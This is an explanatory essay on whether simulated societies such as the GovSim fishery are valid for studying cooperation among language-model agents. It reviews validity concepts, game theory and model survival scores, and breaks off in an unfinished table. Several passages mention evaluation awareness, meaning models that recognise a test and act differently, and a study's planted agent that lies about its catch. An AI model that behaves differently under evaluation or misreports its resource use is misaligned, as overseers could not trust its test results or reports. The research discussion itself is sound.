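# Ecological validity of simulated societies and sandbox environments for studying agent cooperation

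## What ecological validity means for a simulated society

Five AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, share a simulated lake and decide every month how many fish to catch. Whether they preserve the stock or empty it within a few months, a researcher wants to know what she can conclude about real agents that share a real resource.

In psychology, ecological validity is how closely the conditions and behaviour in a study match those of the setting the researcher wants to learn about. The question of ecological validity arises in a growing body of work in which researchers place language-model agents in simulated towns, shared fisheries, narrated social scenes and strategy games, and report whether the agents cooperate. These are all sandboxes, closed simulated environments where the agents' actions do not affect the outside world. In the outside world, the stakes are real,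 nobody knows all the rules, and the same parties can deal with each other for weeks or years.

### A term that changed its meaning

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s to mean how well a cue predicts the thing it signals, which is much narrower than the term's current meaning. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates his idea with an observer who cannot see a stranger's age directly and guesses it from hair colour, skin, posture and clothes. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with the stranger's true age. The correlation between grey hair and the guesses shows how far the observer relies on that cue, and the correlation between true age and the guesses shows how good the guesses are. In this usage, a cue has ecological validity within some environment, and it makes no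 sense to ask whether an experiment has it.

Brunswik's complaint about experiments is the part of his work that matters for a simulated lake. Experimenters of his day ran rats through mazes in which food always lay behind the black door and never behind the white one. Door colour therefore predicted food perfectly, whereas most cues in a natural environment are right only some of the time. His remedy, representative design, was to sample situations as carefully as psychologists sampled subjects. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, holds that a researcher may generalise only to circumstances she has sampled. His standing example is the study of how accurately people judge other people's traits, for which psychologists would recruit fifty to several hundred judges and show them all the same person.

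Studies of language models can easily repeat this mistake. A hundred runs of one lake scenario (a run is one complete execution of a simulation) show how the model's output varies by chance, but they cover only one situation. The resulting narrow error bars apply only to that lake scenario under that prompt.

Hammond records two standing objections to Brunswik. The first is that sampling situations may be impossible. He expected technology to weaken this objection, since recorded radar images and computer displays were making it easier to reproduce the conditions in which people such as weather forecasters work. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, likewise allow researchers either to draw stimuli at random from the environment or to create stimuli that preserve its properties. A simulated society can only use the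 second method, so how well it represents the environment depends on which properties its builder preserves. The second objection is that many experimenters do not want to generalise beyond the laboratory. Hammond considered this an impasse and asked only that authors make their position clear.

The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, defined ecological validity differently, as the extent to which the environment, as the subjects experience it, has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By the 1970s his colleagues were calling a study ecologically valid if it took place in a natural setting and used everyday objects and activities. Bronfenbrenner rejected this as unsound because it judges a study by its location without regard to the question being studied. A laboratory is a better place than the home to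 study how a child behaves with its mother in an unfamiliar place, but it gives misleading results about ordinary family life. Parents acted more positively towards their children in the laboratory than at home, and infants smiled and looked more at their fathers than their mothers at home but did the reverse in the laboratory.

Bronfenbrenner's definition applies well to language models if "experience" means whatever the model extracts from its input. A researcher may assume that her agents face a fishing problem while the model classifies the text as a textbook exercise or a safety test. AI researchers call this evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states it or researchers detect it. A study in which this occurs lacks ecological validity in Bronfenbrenner's sense, however realistic the simulated environment is.

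Today's use is looser than either. People call an experiment ecologically valid when it resembles "the real world", but seldom define the resemblance. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a review of articles from 2013 to 2025, found that ten studies, 14.1% of its sample, used "ecological" mainly to signal real-world relevance. The entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes researchers who use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, recount a similar dispute from before the term existed, between Wesley Mills and the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes. Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had pointed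 to no concrete fault in the boxes and "simply names them unnatural". Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to drop talk of the real world and specify the context of interest, even if that means writing about "cake-baking attention" rather than attention in general.

Ecological validity, as defined at the start, is how far the conditions and behaviour in a study match those of the setting the researcher wants to learn about. Nobody can assess it until the researcher names that setting, and the same simulated lake may be a fair model of one setting and a poor one of another. The term also applies to studies without living participants. *Ecological validity of cost-effectiveness models of universal HPV vaccination*, a protocol for a review in health economics, uses it to mean how well models mimic reality on the characteristics relevant to the theory.

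A simulation can match human behaviour at one level but not at another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a language model with human data from a cooperation experiment on networks. The model reproduced the group's pattern of cooperation, an early decay followed by a plateau, but, as the title indicates, it did not faithfully reproduce individual behaviour.

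### Internal, construct and external validity

Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with ecological validity, and the lake supplies an example of each.

Internal validity is how sure we can be that the factor the researcher varied caused the result. Suppose she lets the agents talk to one another and the fish last longer. If the prompt for the talking agents also contained an extra sentence about sustainable fishing, she cannot tell whether the talking or the sentence made the fish last longer.

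Construct validity is whether a procedure measures what the researcher thinks it measures. For example, a researcher may record small catches as cooperation, but an agent might take only six tonnes because the prompt's sample answer contained the number six.

External validity is whether a result holds for other participants, tasks and situations. Our researcher repeats the study with a different model and a shared pasture instead of the lake, and gets the same result.

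Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, see very little difference between external and ecological validity. They split ecological validity into representativeness (whether the study resembles the everyday case) and generalizability (whether the finding holds there), and give more weight to generalizability. Their best evidence comes from deliberately artificial experiments. In 1897 Adolf Jost found that people recalled nonsense syllables three times better after 24 repetitions spread over twelve days than after 24 spread over three. Although the task was unrepresentative, the advantage of spaced practice later turned up in classrooms and among post office workers learning to type postcodes.

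It is still useful to distinguish ecological from external validity in simulated societies. A result can hold across different models, wordings and stories, and so have considerable external validity, even if every study took place in a sandbox with twelve rounds and no consequences. High internal validity is not enough either. Kvavilashvili and Ellis note that poor control can ruin generalizability but good control does not guarantee it, and they expect researchers to demonstrate it. Bronfenbrenner similarly asked for empirical evidence that behaviour in the study is related to similar activity in the setting to which the results are meant to apply, covering the pattern of relationships as well as the averages.

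### Social dilemmas

Most of the studies concern social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Theorists call it a matrix game because a small table describes the whole game. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

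| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Game theorists call such games general-sum because the players' gains do not cancel out, so both can win or lose together.

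Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose the gains from cooperating later. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and from then on always defects. Steady cooperation earns 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, or 3/(1 − p). A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well whenever p is one half or more. If both players know which round is the last, however, this reasoning fails. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Telling agents in the prompt how many rounds remain can therefore change their incentive to cooperate.

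The public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups. For example, four players each hold 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

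A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse can destroy. Unlike in the public-goods game, the damage accumulates. Suppose a lake holds at most 60 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season's catch doubles before the next, up to that limit. If five fishers take 6 tonnes each, they leave 30, the stock returns to 60, and they can continue indefinitely. If one of them takes 12 tonnes in a single season, the lake recovers only to 48. If all five then go back to 6 tonnes each without adjusting for the smaller stock, it falls to 36 and then to 12, which is less than their usual total catch of 30, so they empty the lake in the fourth season. GovSim, a fishery simulation with language-model agents, has this general structure.

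### What an agent in a sandbox consists of

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent to a language model and a harness, the code that wraps around the model and controls how and when to call it. A simulated society can be divided further into prompt, persona, memory, permitted actions and environment code. The prompt is the text the model receives at each call, including the rules, the current state of the lake and a request for a decision. The persona is the part of the prompt that assigns a character, perhaps a cautious fisher with two children. A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so the code keeps a memory by storing earlier events and copying some of them back into the prompt. Permitted actions are the moves the code accepts, which may be a single number at the lake and may include walking,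 talking and trading in a simulated town. The environment code subtracts the catch, computes regrowth, and determines who moves when and what each agent sees. In some simulations another language model, called the game master, does part of this work. An agent with a persona, a memory and a way to act in a simulated world is often called a generative agent.

A researcher chooses each part of a simulated society, and any of these choices can produce what looks like a social result. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes that the behaviour of synthetic participants can be sensitive to both model and prompt design. It also notes that most checks so far cover one simulated user talking to one assistant, while groups raise the further question of how collaboration emerges among several agents.

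Even the order in which agents move can affect a simulation's outcome, and this was a problem before language models. Istrate (2021) observes in *Models we Can Trust* that researchers who build agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, do not agree on what validation means. In his toy example, agents prefer state A to state B and switch to A when their turn comes, so one would expect them all to end up in A. That conclusion is false if each agent has even a tiny chance of picking B, or if the scheduler skips one agent forever.

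### Five features on which sandbox and open setting can differ

To apply the definition, the researcher has to name a target. If her target is a group of agents run by several companies and sharing one pool of server capacity, her simulated lake can differ from that setting in five features: stakes, information, length, possible actions and population.

Stakes are the consequences of the agents' choices. Nobody goes hungry when simulated fish run out, but an exhausted server pool stops somebody's work. Experiments with people can narrow this gap by paying participants, but a language model isn't paid in simulation or in deployment, so it is unclear what would count as raising the stakes for it. Information is what the agents know about the rules, the state of the resource and one another. A prompt may state exactly how fast the fish regrow, whereas a company can only estimate next month's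 demand for servers. Length is the number of rounds and the time they span, which determines how much an agent must remember and how far small errors can compound.

Possible actions differ more than they appear to in the game tables. At the lake an agent submits a number, while an agent with access to a company's systems could also write to a rival's agent, misreport its use, ask a human to step in, or find an unforeseen way around the quota. Finally, population is who takes part. Five copies of one model under five names are an unusual society, whereas the server pool would bring together different models under instructions from different firms, with some human involvement.

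A study can closely match its target on one of these features and poorly on another, so simply calling it "valid" or "invalid" is not very informative. For example, a simulated lake may have realistic uncertainty about regrowth but last only a dozen rounds.

Some researchers prefer simple games, where they can control every feature and trace a result to its cause. Others build rich environments because they expect cooperation in open settings to depend on features that simple games leave out.

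## Simulating people and testing AI agents as two different aims

A researcher may run the simulated lake to learn about people, such as the members of a fishing village, or about AI agents, such as those that several companies will deploy on a shared server pool. In the first case, the five agents stand in for villagers, so she has to check their catches against those of real villagers or paid laboratory participants. In the second, the agents are themselves the subject and need not resemble villagers, so she has to check the simulation against the setting in which such agents will operate. Both studies can use identical code and prompts, but different evidence would show that their conclusions are wrong.

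Simulating people is the older aim. Social scientists simulated interacting individuals with hand-written rules long before language models existed, and van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual purpose as trying out hypotheses about human behaviour where real experiments are difficult or costly. Testing AI agents became an aim when companies could put such agents to work. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulations run by a game master, and sorts its users by motive. "Evaluationists" compare AI systems and want standard scenarios, clear scores and unfamiliar partners for the agents to play with. "Simulationists" want to model real social dynamics as faithfully as possible, and "Dramatists" want a good story.

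These motives require different designs. A fair contest needs balanced starting positions, while a faithful village might have two rich boat owners and forty people in debt to them. Vezhnevets and colleagues think one flexible library can serve everybody, which is plausible as a point about software. But if it does, a reader cannot tell from the software which aim a study had. A fair contest is also not enough for the second aim as defined here, because it can rank agents correctly on a scenario that no deployed agent will ever face.

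### Features that are faults for one aim only

Running all the agents on one model is a serious fault if they stand in for people, because their behaviour varies too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training, which rewards the most probable text and so favours common responses over rare ones, even when prompts assign different characters. The paper calls the result an "average persona". In one of its examples, each player guesses a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as human players, 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers in between much less often.

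A variation on the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much differences between individuals can matter. Ten fishers share a lake, and each starts to overfish once a certain number of others have done so. That number is 0 for the first fisher, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9. The first fisher overfishes unprompted, which sets off the second, then the third, until all ten are overfishing. If all ten instead had the average threshold of 4.5, none would start, so a simulation that got the average fisher exactly right but left out the differences would wrongly predict no overfishing.

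When a study tests AI agents rather than simulating people, similarity among the agents may be realistic. If a company runs fifty copies of one model as purchasing agents, they will behave in much the same way and may all request the same server in the same minute. Giving each copy an invented biography would hide this effect, which the researcher should be studying. But if several companies and several models share the server pool, a simulation with such similar agents would be unrealistic.

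*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses the term "substitution thesis" for the idea that agents which emulate humans can replace human participants. The study used short surveys to elicit each agent's preference and openness to persuasion, then had agents converse and recorded whether they agreed. Pairs with opposed preferences and little openness should have disagreed, but they agreed. Each conversation looked plausible by itself, and the inconsistency appeared only in comparison with the survey answers. A simulated village of agents this agreeable would settle on a fishing quota much more easily than real villagers would.

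A company that deploys the same model with a short, neutral instruction will probably get the same agreeable agent, though, so a researcher who prompts her test agents to be more quarrelsome makes them less like the agents she is studying. This defence of agreeable test agents has limits, because companies may tell their agents to bargain hard, and models change. Wu and colleagues report a study in which Llama 2 was far more cooperative than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while its successor, Llama 3, was markedly more exploitative.

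The training data of language models also includes accounts of classic experiments such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) mentions informal trials from early 2024 in which most models, when asked, claimed to have based their choices on the existing literature. This familiarity makes a model a poor simulated participant, just as it would make a person a poor subject. A test of an agent, however, should let the effects of this training show, because the agent will have the same training when deployed. If text about overgrazed pastures makes it more careful with a shared server pool, that care is part of how it behaves.

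The last feature is that agents have no body and no lifetime. Sceptics whom Wu and colleagues cite argue that language models lack the survival objectives that shape human thought, and Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, add that the models' emotional language has no link to motivation or physiology. A villager who takes too few fish goes hungry, and one who takes too many may leave her children an empty lake, but an agent can only produce text about these things. An agent on the server pool doesn't get hungry either, and its operator can copy it, restart it or wipe its memory. Adding hunger would therefore make the simulation unrealistic for the second aim, testing AI agents.

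### When the agents recognise the experiment

Having read about an experiment is different from recognising that the current prompt describes one. Recognition harms both aims for different reasons.

When language models simulate people, a result recalled from training data can look exactly like a new one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this problem in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, which criticizes an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). In that experiment, code pairs agents at random and each agent picks a word. Both agents are rewarded if their words match and penalized if they don't, and after a match the code cuts both agents' word lists down to the matched word. Eventually the whole population uses one word. Barrie and Törnberg objected that cutting the lists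 biases the game towards agreement. They also showed the prompt to a language model, which identified a coordination game, advised repeating a successful move and predicted rapid convergence.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that every model they asked had misread the prompt as describing a game between two players. The models advised pairs to keep their first successful word, but if all pairs did so, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. They also pointed out that a small committed minority could overturn an established word, which should not happen if the models were reproducing a known outcome, and that Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned an agreed word without such a minority. They had chosen this game partly because the literature does not specify which word should win.

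The reply makes a good case that populations of language models have dynamics of their own. It is less useful to someone who wants to cite the experiment as evidence of how human conventions form. That person would need to know that the agents settled on a word in the way people do, which doesn't follow from showing that they did not recite the outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model has memorized.

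When the agents themselves are the subject, the main worry is whether an agent that recognizes the simulated lake as a test behaves as it would at work, rather than whether it recalls published results. It might fish sparingly because the prompt looks like a test of restraint, or ruthlessly because it treats the task as a game to win, and on a real server pool it would have neither cue. Changing the payoffs and the story so that no published result fits may prevent recall, but the prompt can still be obviously a test. To make the test look like work, the researcher has to include the tools, logs and irrelevant messages of a real job.

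People in laboratories also know they are in an experiment, so this awareness alone does not distinguish them from the agents. But they usually do not know what earlier participants did.

### What simulations of people can claim

The case for simulating people with language models is practical. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some are unethical. Older simulations avoided these problems, but a programmer had to write each rule of behaviour, which made the agents stiff and hard to transfer to new scenarios. Language-model agents can talk, bargain and take on roles without such rules. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues call simulation with language models a promising research method, provided that researchers deal with problems such as bias and lack of diversity.

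The best evidence for using simulations to study people is that GPT-4's simulated responses correlate strongly with measured treatment effects across hundreds of comparisons, including some from after the model's training data ended. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper, accepts this result but argues that it does not justify replacing human participants. The same outcomes could come from recalled training data, compliance with the assigned role or real interaction among the agents, and an accurate forecast does not show which of these produced it. Forecasting and generating hypotheses remain legitimate uses of simulations.

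Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, locate the trouble mostly outside the agents. They grant that an agent can sound like a voter or a patient while deciding in a way that no voter or patient would. Their more distinctive point is that societies consist of more than people exchanging messages. Voting rules, prices, enforcement and the ranking of posts determine what people see and can do, and the same population may behave very differently when these change. They therefore want researchers to write down, as separate parts of the simulator:

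1. who sees what at each step,
2. who gets to act,
3. how each agent chooses an action from what it sees and remembers,
4. how its memory then changes,
5. how the environment responds.

In the lake simulation, a researcher who specifies the fishing order only in the code may attribute an agent's large catches to its persona when the real reason is that it always fishes first.

Li and Tao also distinguish between whether information exists and whether agents are aware of it. A researcher who tests a new fishing quota by adding it to every agent's prompt assumes that the whole village learns of it on the same day. This is unrealistic for villagers but may be quite accurate for company agents, since an operator can put a rule into all their instructions at once. Li and Tao explicitly limit their argument to agents that serve as proxies for people, so only part of it applies to tests of AI agents,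 including the point about who acts when.

Li and Tao answer two objections. The first is that sufficiently human-like agents would produce a realistic society by themselves. They reply that better agents do not determine how information spreads or who enforces the rules. The second is that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of the old simulations, with the language model only adding prose to a fixed mechanism. They admit the tension but reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling, where nobody can inspect them. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a modeller which rules matter, and they leave that to each application.

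Wu and colleagues hold that the claims a researcher can make from a simulation depend on how well its agents match people's average behaviour and variation. If the agents vary too little but their average behaviour matches people's, she may report qualitative patterns for the group, such as that a lake tends to collapse without communication. She should be wary of exact proportions and should not interpret an individual agent's path as a person's. If the average is off as well, she may learn nothing reliable about people from the simulation.

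How much variety a simulation needs depends on the question. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when all agents follow the same simple rule. Wu and colleagues accept this, but note that mathematics can often predict what identical agents will do, and ask what a simulation then adds. They also reject detailed replication of reality as a primary goal, arguing that more detail brings more assumptions and makes a model harder to check. Concordia's Simulationists, who want as much fidelity as possible, would presumably disagree.

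### Producing a pattern and producing it by the right mechanism

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes generative sufficiency from mechanistic plausibility. A simulation has generative sufficiency if it can produce the pattern of interest. It has mechanistic plausibility to the extent that there is reason to think the pattern arises in the same way in the world. The paper illustrates the difference with the philosopher Carl Craver's example of a slide rule, which multiplies correctly but not in the way people do.

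Their scale has four levels, based on how much the modeller commits to. At Level 0 she only runs a simulation, for instance of agents fishing, and observes it. At Level 1 she defines a target, for instance that the fish stock collapses within twelve months, and shows that the simulation produces it. The mechanism does not matter at this level, so she can prompt the agents to be greedy. At Level 2 she adds a hypothesis and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world. She might propose that stocks collapse because fishers cannot see one another's catches. Each agent would represent a villager, and the hidden catch records would represent boats that land at night. She can now meaningfully ask what would happen if the records were public. At Level 3 she adds evidence, such as real catch data to set the starting values, or an experiment in which publishing the records prevents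 collapse in the simulated lake, as it has in real ones.

Models can meet Level 3 to different degrees, but none can reach its end point, which Zhao and colleagues call Ω. Settling one mechanism raises questions about the smaller ones inside it, and when a prediction fails, modellers cannot tell from the failure which component was wrong. Zhao and colleagues still see value in low-level models. A Level 1 model can forecast under familiar conditions, much as a barometer forecasts the weather without causing it. Using such a model to predict the effect of a new policy is a mistake, because the prediction then relies on a mechanism the modeller has not proposed.

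They find that researchers often make a related mistake, treating evidence that agents function as evidence that a simulated society is realistic. For example, showing that each agent remembers what happened yesterday is evidence that the agents function, but no evidence that their simulated village resembles a real one.

Earlier research on cooperation gives reason for caution. Robert Axelrod, who made the repeated prisoner's dilemma famous through computer simulations, treated arms races and crisis bargaining as instances of it and thought that advice to players might also help national leaders. Zhao and colleagues cite Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova, who count more than 16,000 articles on the dilemma since 1960 and conclude that it has largely failed to explain what social scientists care about. Eckhart Arnold complains that modellers, when challenged, fall back on calling their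 models merely heuristic. He thinks the usual defence, that every model simplifies, holds only if one can distinguish the causes in the model from the other causes at work in the real case.

Tests of language models in cooperation games are mostly at Level 1 on this scale, because researchers use them to find out what the models can do. The agents in these tests are the ones being studied, so they don't need to be mapped to anything else, but the simulated lake does. A researcher who concludes from the lake that AI agents will exhaust shared servers is assuming that the lake represents the servers and the prompt represents a company's instructions, and she needs evidence for both assumptions.

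### How papers slide from one aim to the other

The conventions experiment shows how easily the two aims can be mixed. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* opens with the role of conventions in human social and economic life, then asks whether they also arise among language-model agents. It later describes the finding as relevant to all multi-agent systems, including "in-silico" experiments that emulate human social networks, and to the stability of cooperative AI. The research question is about the agents themselves, but the discussion of its significance also treats them as possible stand-ins for people. Wu and colleagues cite the experiment on the optimistic side of the debate about simulating people, as evidence that language models can reproduce the spontaneous emergence of complex social structures.

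Reviewers sometimes classify the same study under different aims. Zhao and colleagues list the work of Akata and colleagues, who had language models play repeated games, among tests of what models can do. Wu and colleagues include it in a review of social simulations and score it as only partly matching human data. That mismatch would make the study a partial failure as a simulation of people, but in a test of language models it is a finding about how they play.

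That review also lists GovSim, the fishery simulation, as having no human baseline. This is a large gap if GovSim's agents are meant to represent fishers. If the aim is to study the AI agents themselves, GovSim needs to be compared with AI agents that draw on a real shared resource.

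## Experiments with a simulated shared resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether a group of language-model agents can use a renewable resource without destroying it. Several later experiments have reused or altered GovSim.

### A month at the lake

Five agents named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. They run on the same language model and receive the same instructions. Every month each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes, and the code carries out all five choices at once, so no agent gains by fishing first. If the agents' choices add up to more fish than the lake holds, the code distributes the fish at random, unit by unit. A mayor then announces what each agent caught, the agents talk in a group chat, and each one records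 what to remember. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. A run lasts at most twelve months and stops early if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, because the fish then no longer recover.

In the pasture scenario, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. Grass and clean water double every month, as the fish do, so all three scenarios are the same game with different descriptions.

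Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the most that the group can take in a month without shrinking the stock. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, and g is the factor by which the remaining stock grows, the threshold is

f(t) = max { x : g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

With g = 2, the condition holds as long as x is at most half of h(t), so from a full lake the group can take 50 tonnes every month, or 10 per agent. The table gives the stock at the start of each month if all five agents always ask for the same amount.

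| | 10 tonnes each | 12 tonnes each | 20 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 2 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Month 3 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Month 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent's total over twelve months | 120 | 32 on average | 20 |

If each agent takes 12 tonnes a month, the damage accumulates as it did in the 60-tonne lake described earlier, and in the third month the agents ask for more fish than there are. By taking two extra tonnes a month, each agent loses almost three quarters of its yearly income. After the first month, the agents could still repair the damage by taking 6 tonnes each for one month, which would bring the lake from 80 tonnes back to 100.

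An agent in this game earns less by taking everything at once than by showing restraint. If the other four ask for 10 tonnes each and John asks for all 100, he gets about 60 tonnes once, half of what a year of restraint would bring him. He does better if he takes 14 tonnes every month and the others cut back to 9 each to protect the lake. The monthly total is still 50, and he ends the year with 168 tonnes to their 108. So an agent that helps to empty the lake in January has probably planned badly, unless it expected the others to empty it anyway. This matters for construct validity, because a low score may reflect poor foresight rather than unwillingness to cooperate. Agents are told to optimize income "in the long run over many months" but not that the run stops at twelve, so they have no known final month in which to take everything. By contrast, in MoralSim, a later set of games, the most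 profitable move can be plainly unethical, such as breaking a contract.

GovSim has six metrics:

- Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5.
- Survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months.
- Total gain is the sum of an agent's catches.
- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the possible 600 tonnes (50 a month for twelve months). It is 27% at 12 each and 17% at 20 each.
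- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total gains, so it is highest when everyone ends with the same amount.
- Over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable level. The published formula compares one agent's catch with f(t), although f(t) is defined for the whole group. The measure makes sense only with one agent's share of it.

### The results of 2024

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate at 53.3%, or 8 of 15 runs, with five runs per scenario. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, Qwen-110B 20% and GPT-4 6.7%. The other models all had a rate of zero, and most of them used up the resource in the first month or soon after. Their agents typically gained 20 units each.

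The 54% is an average over three scenarios with very different results. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the stock alive in all five runs. GPT-4o therefore succeeded in only three of its ten pasture and pollution runs, and GPT-4-turbo in one of ten. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one variable, whereas the other scenarios link two, such as sheep and grass. Testing GPT-4-turbo on only the fishery, or on only the other two scenarios, would have led to opposite conclusions about whether it preserves the commons.

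Survival is also a poor measure of how well the agents use the resource. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo's agents gained about 109 tonnes each and GPT-4o's about 71, so GPT-4o's agents kept the lake alive partly by catching fewer fish than they safely could have. In GovSim, the smaller catch doesn't harm the agents further, because they can't starve.

Piatti and colleagues also tested each model separately on the skills the game needs. Models that more often picked a sustainable catch when asked alone survived longer, and this score accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. No model picked a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. The correlation fits the view that the 2024 failures were largely failures of foresight, but it cannot show that this skill caused the longer survival, because stronger models are usually better at everything.

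Removing the group chat led agents to overuse the resource by 22% in the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. When agents could talk, they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level in most conversations.

The researchers also tested universalization, or asking "what if everybody did that?", which moral psychologists have studied in people facing social dilemmas. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone fished more than a certain number of tonnes, the lake population would shrink next month. Average survival time rose by four months and total gain by 29 units. But the added sentence also contains the sustainable catch, so an agent that ignored the moral idea could copy the number. A control prompt that gave the number without saying what happens if everyone exceeds it would separate the two explanations.

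### Scores with models of 2025 and 2026

Because the code is public, other researchers could rerun the original experiments, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) does, and test newer models in the same simulated lake. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents on six models. Groups without a deliberately uncooperative agent survived in all runs on GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 80% on Llama 3.1 405B, 33% on Mistral Large, 20% on Llama 3.3 70B and none on Mistral 7B.

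The most recent scores come from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which changed one important rule. Each of the five agents needs 7 tonnes a month, and an agent that cannot cover this from its catch and savings drops out permanently. The lake can still yield 50 tonnes a month, and the agents need only 35 in total. Each model played five runs.

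| Model | Lake lasted twelve months | Lake lasted and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

With five runs, 60% and 80% differ by a single run, so most of the ranking means little. The extremes are clearer. Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake after 2.6 months on average. Mistral Large 3 always preserved it, but on average fewer than two of its five agents remained at the end. These runs would count as perfect under the original survival rate.

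Two models already had perfect fishery scores in 2024, and Rehm used only the fishery, so these figures do not show progress from 54% to 100%. The change is that some small, cheap models now get perfect fishery scores too. Neither study includes the largest models of autumn 2026, which could score higher or, since the ranking depends little on model size, lower.

A GovSim score depends on the prompt about as much as on the model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion from GovSim and compared two reasoning prompts. Agents told to predict what the others would do and respond to that prediction reached a total gain of 207, while agents told to work out their own part of the work from the situation and their role reached 400. Yuan, Fang and colleagues argue that identical agents learn nothing by predicting one another, since each only repeats its own reasoning.

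Groups with perfect scores can also fail when one member differs from the rest. Kulshreshtha and colleagues added a single agent with a month-by-month plan to exploit the group, for instance by lying about its catch or buying up fish in a panic. Survival fell from 100% to 20% for GPT-5-mini and to zero for GPT-4.1-mini. Piatti and colleagues had found a smaller drop with GPT-4o, from 53% to 33%, when a newcomer who cared only about profit joined four agents after three months. In at least one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less. These mixed groups are a better guide than uniform ones to a server pool shared by several companies.

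### How the lake compares with a real commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, including some that their users had managed for generations and others that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. These principles make a useful checklist for a simulation.

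| Ostrom's principle | In GovSim |
|---|---|
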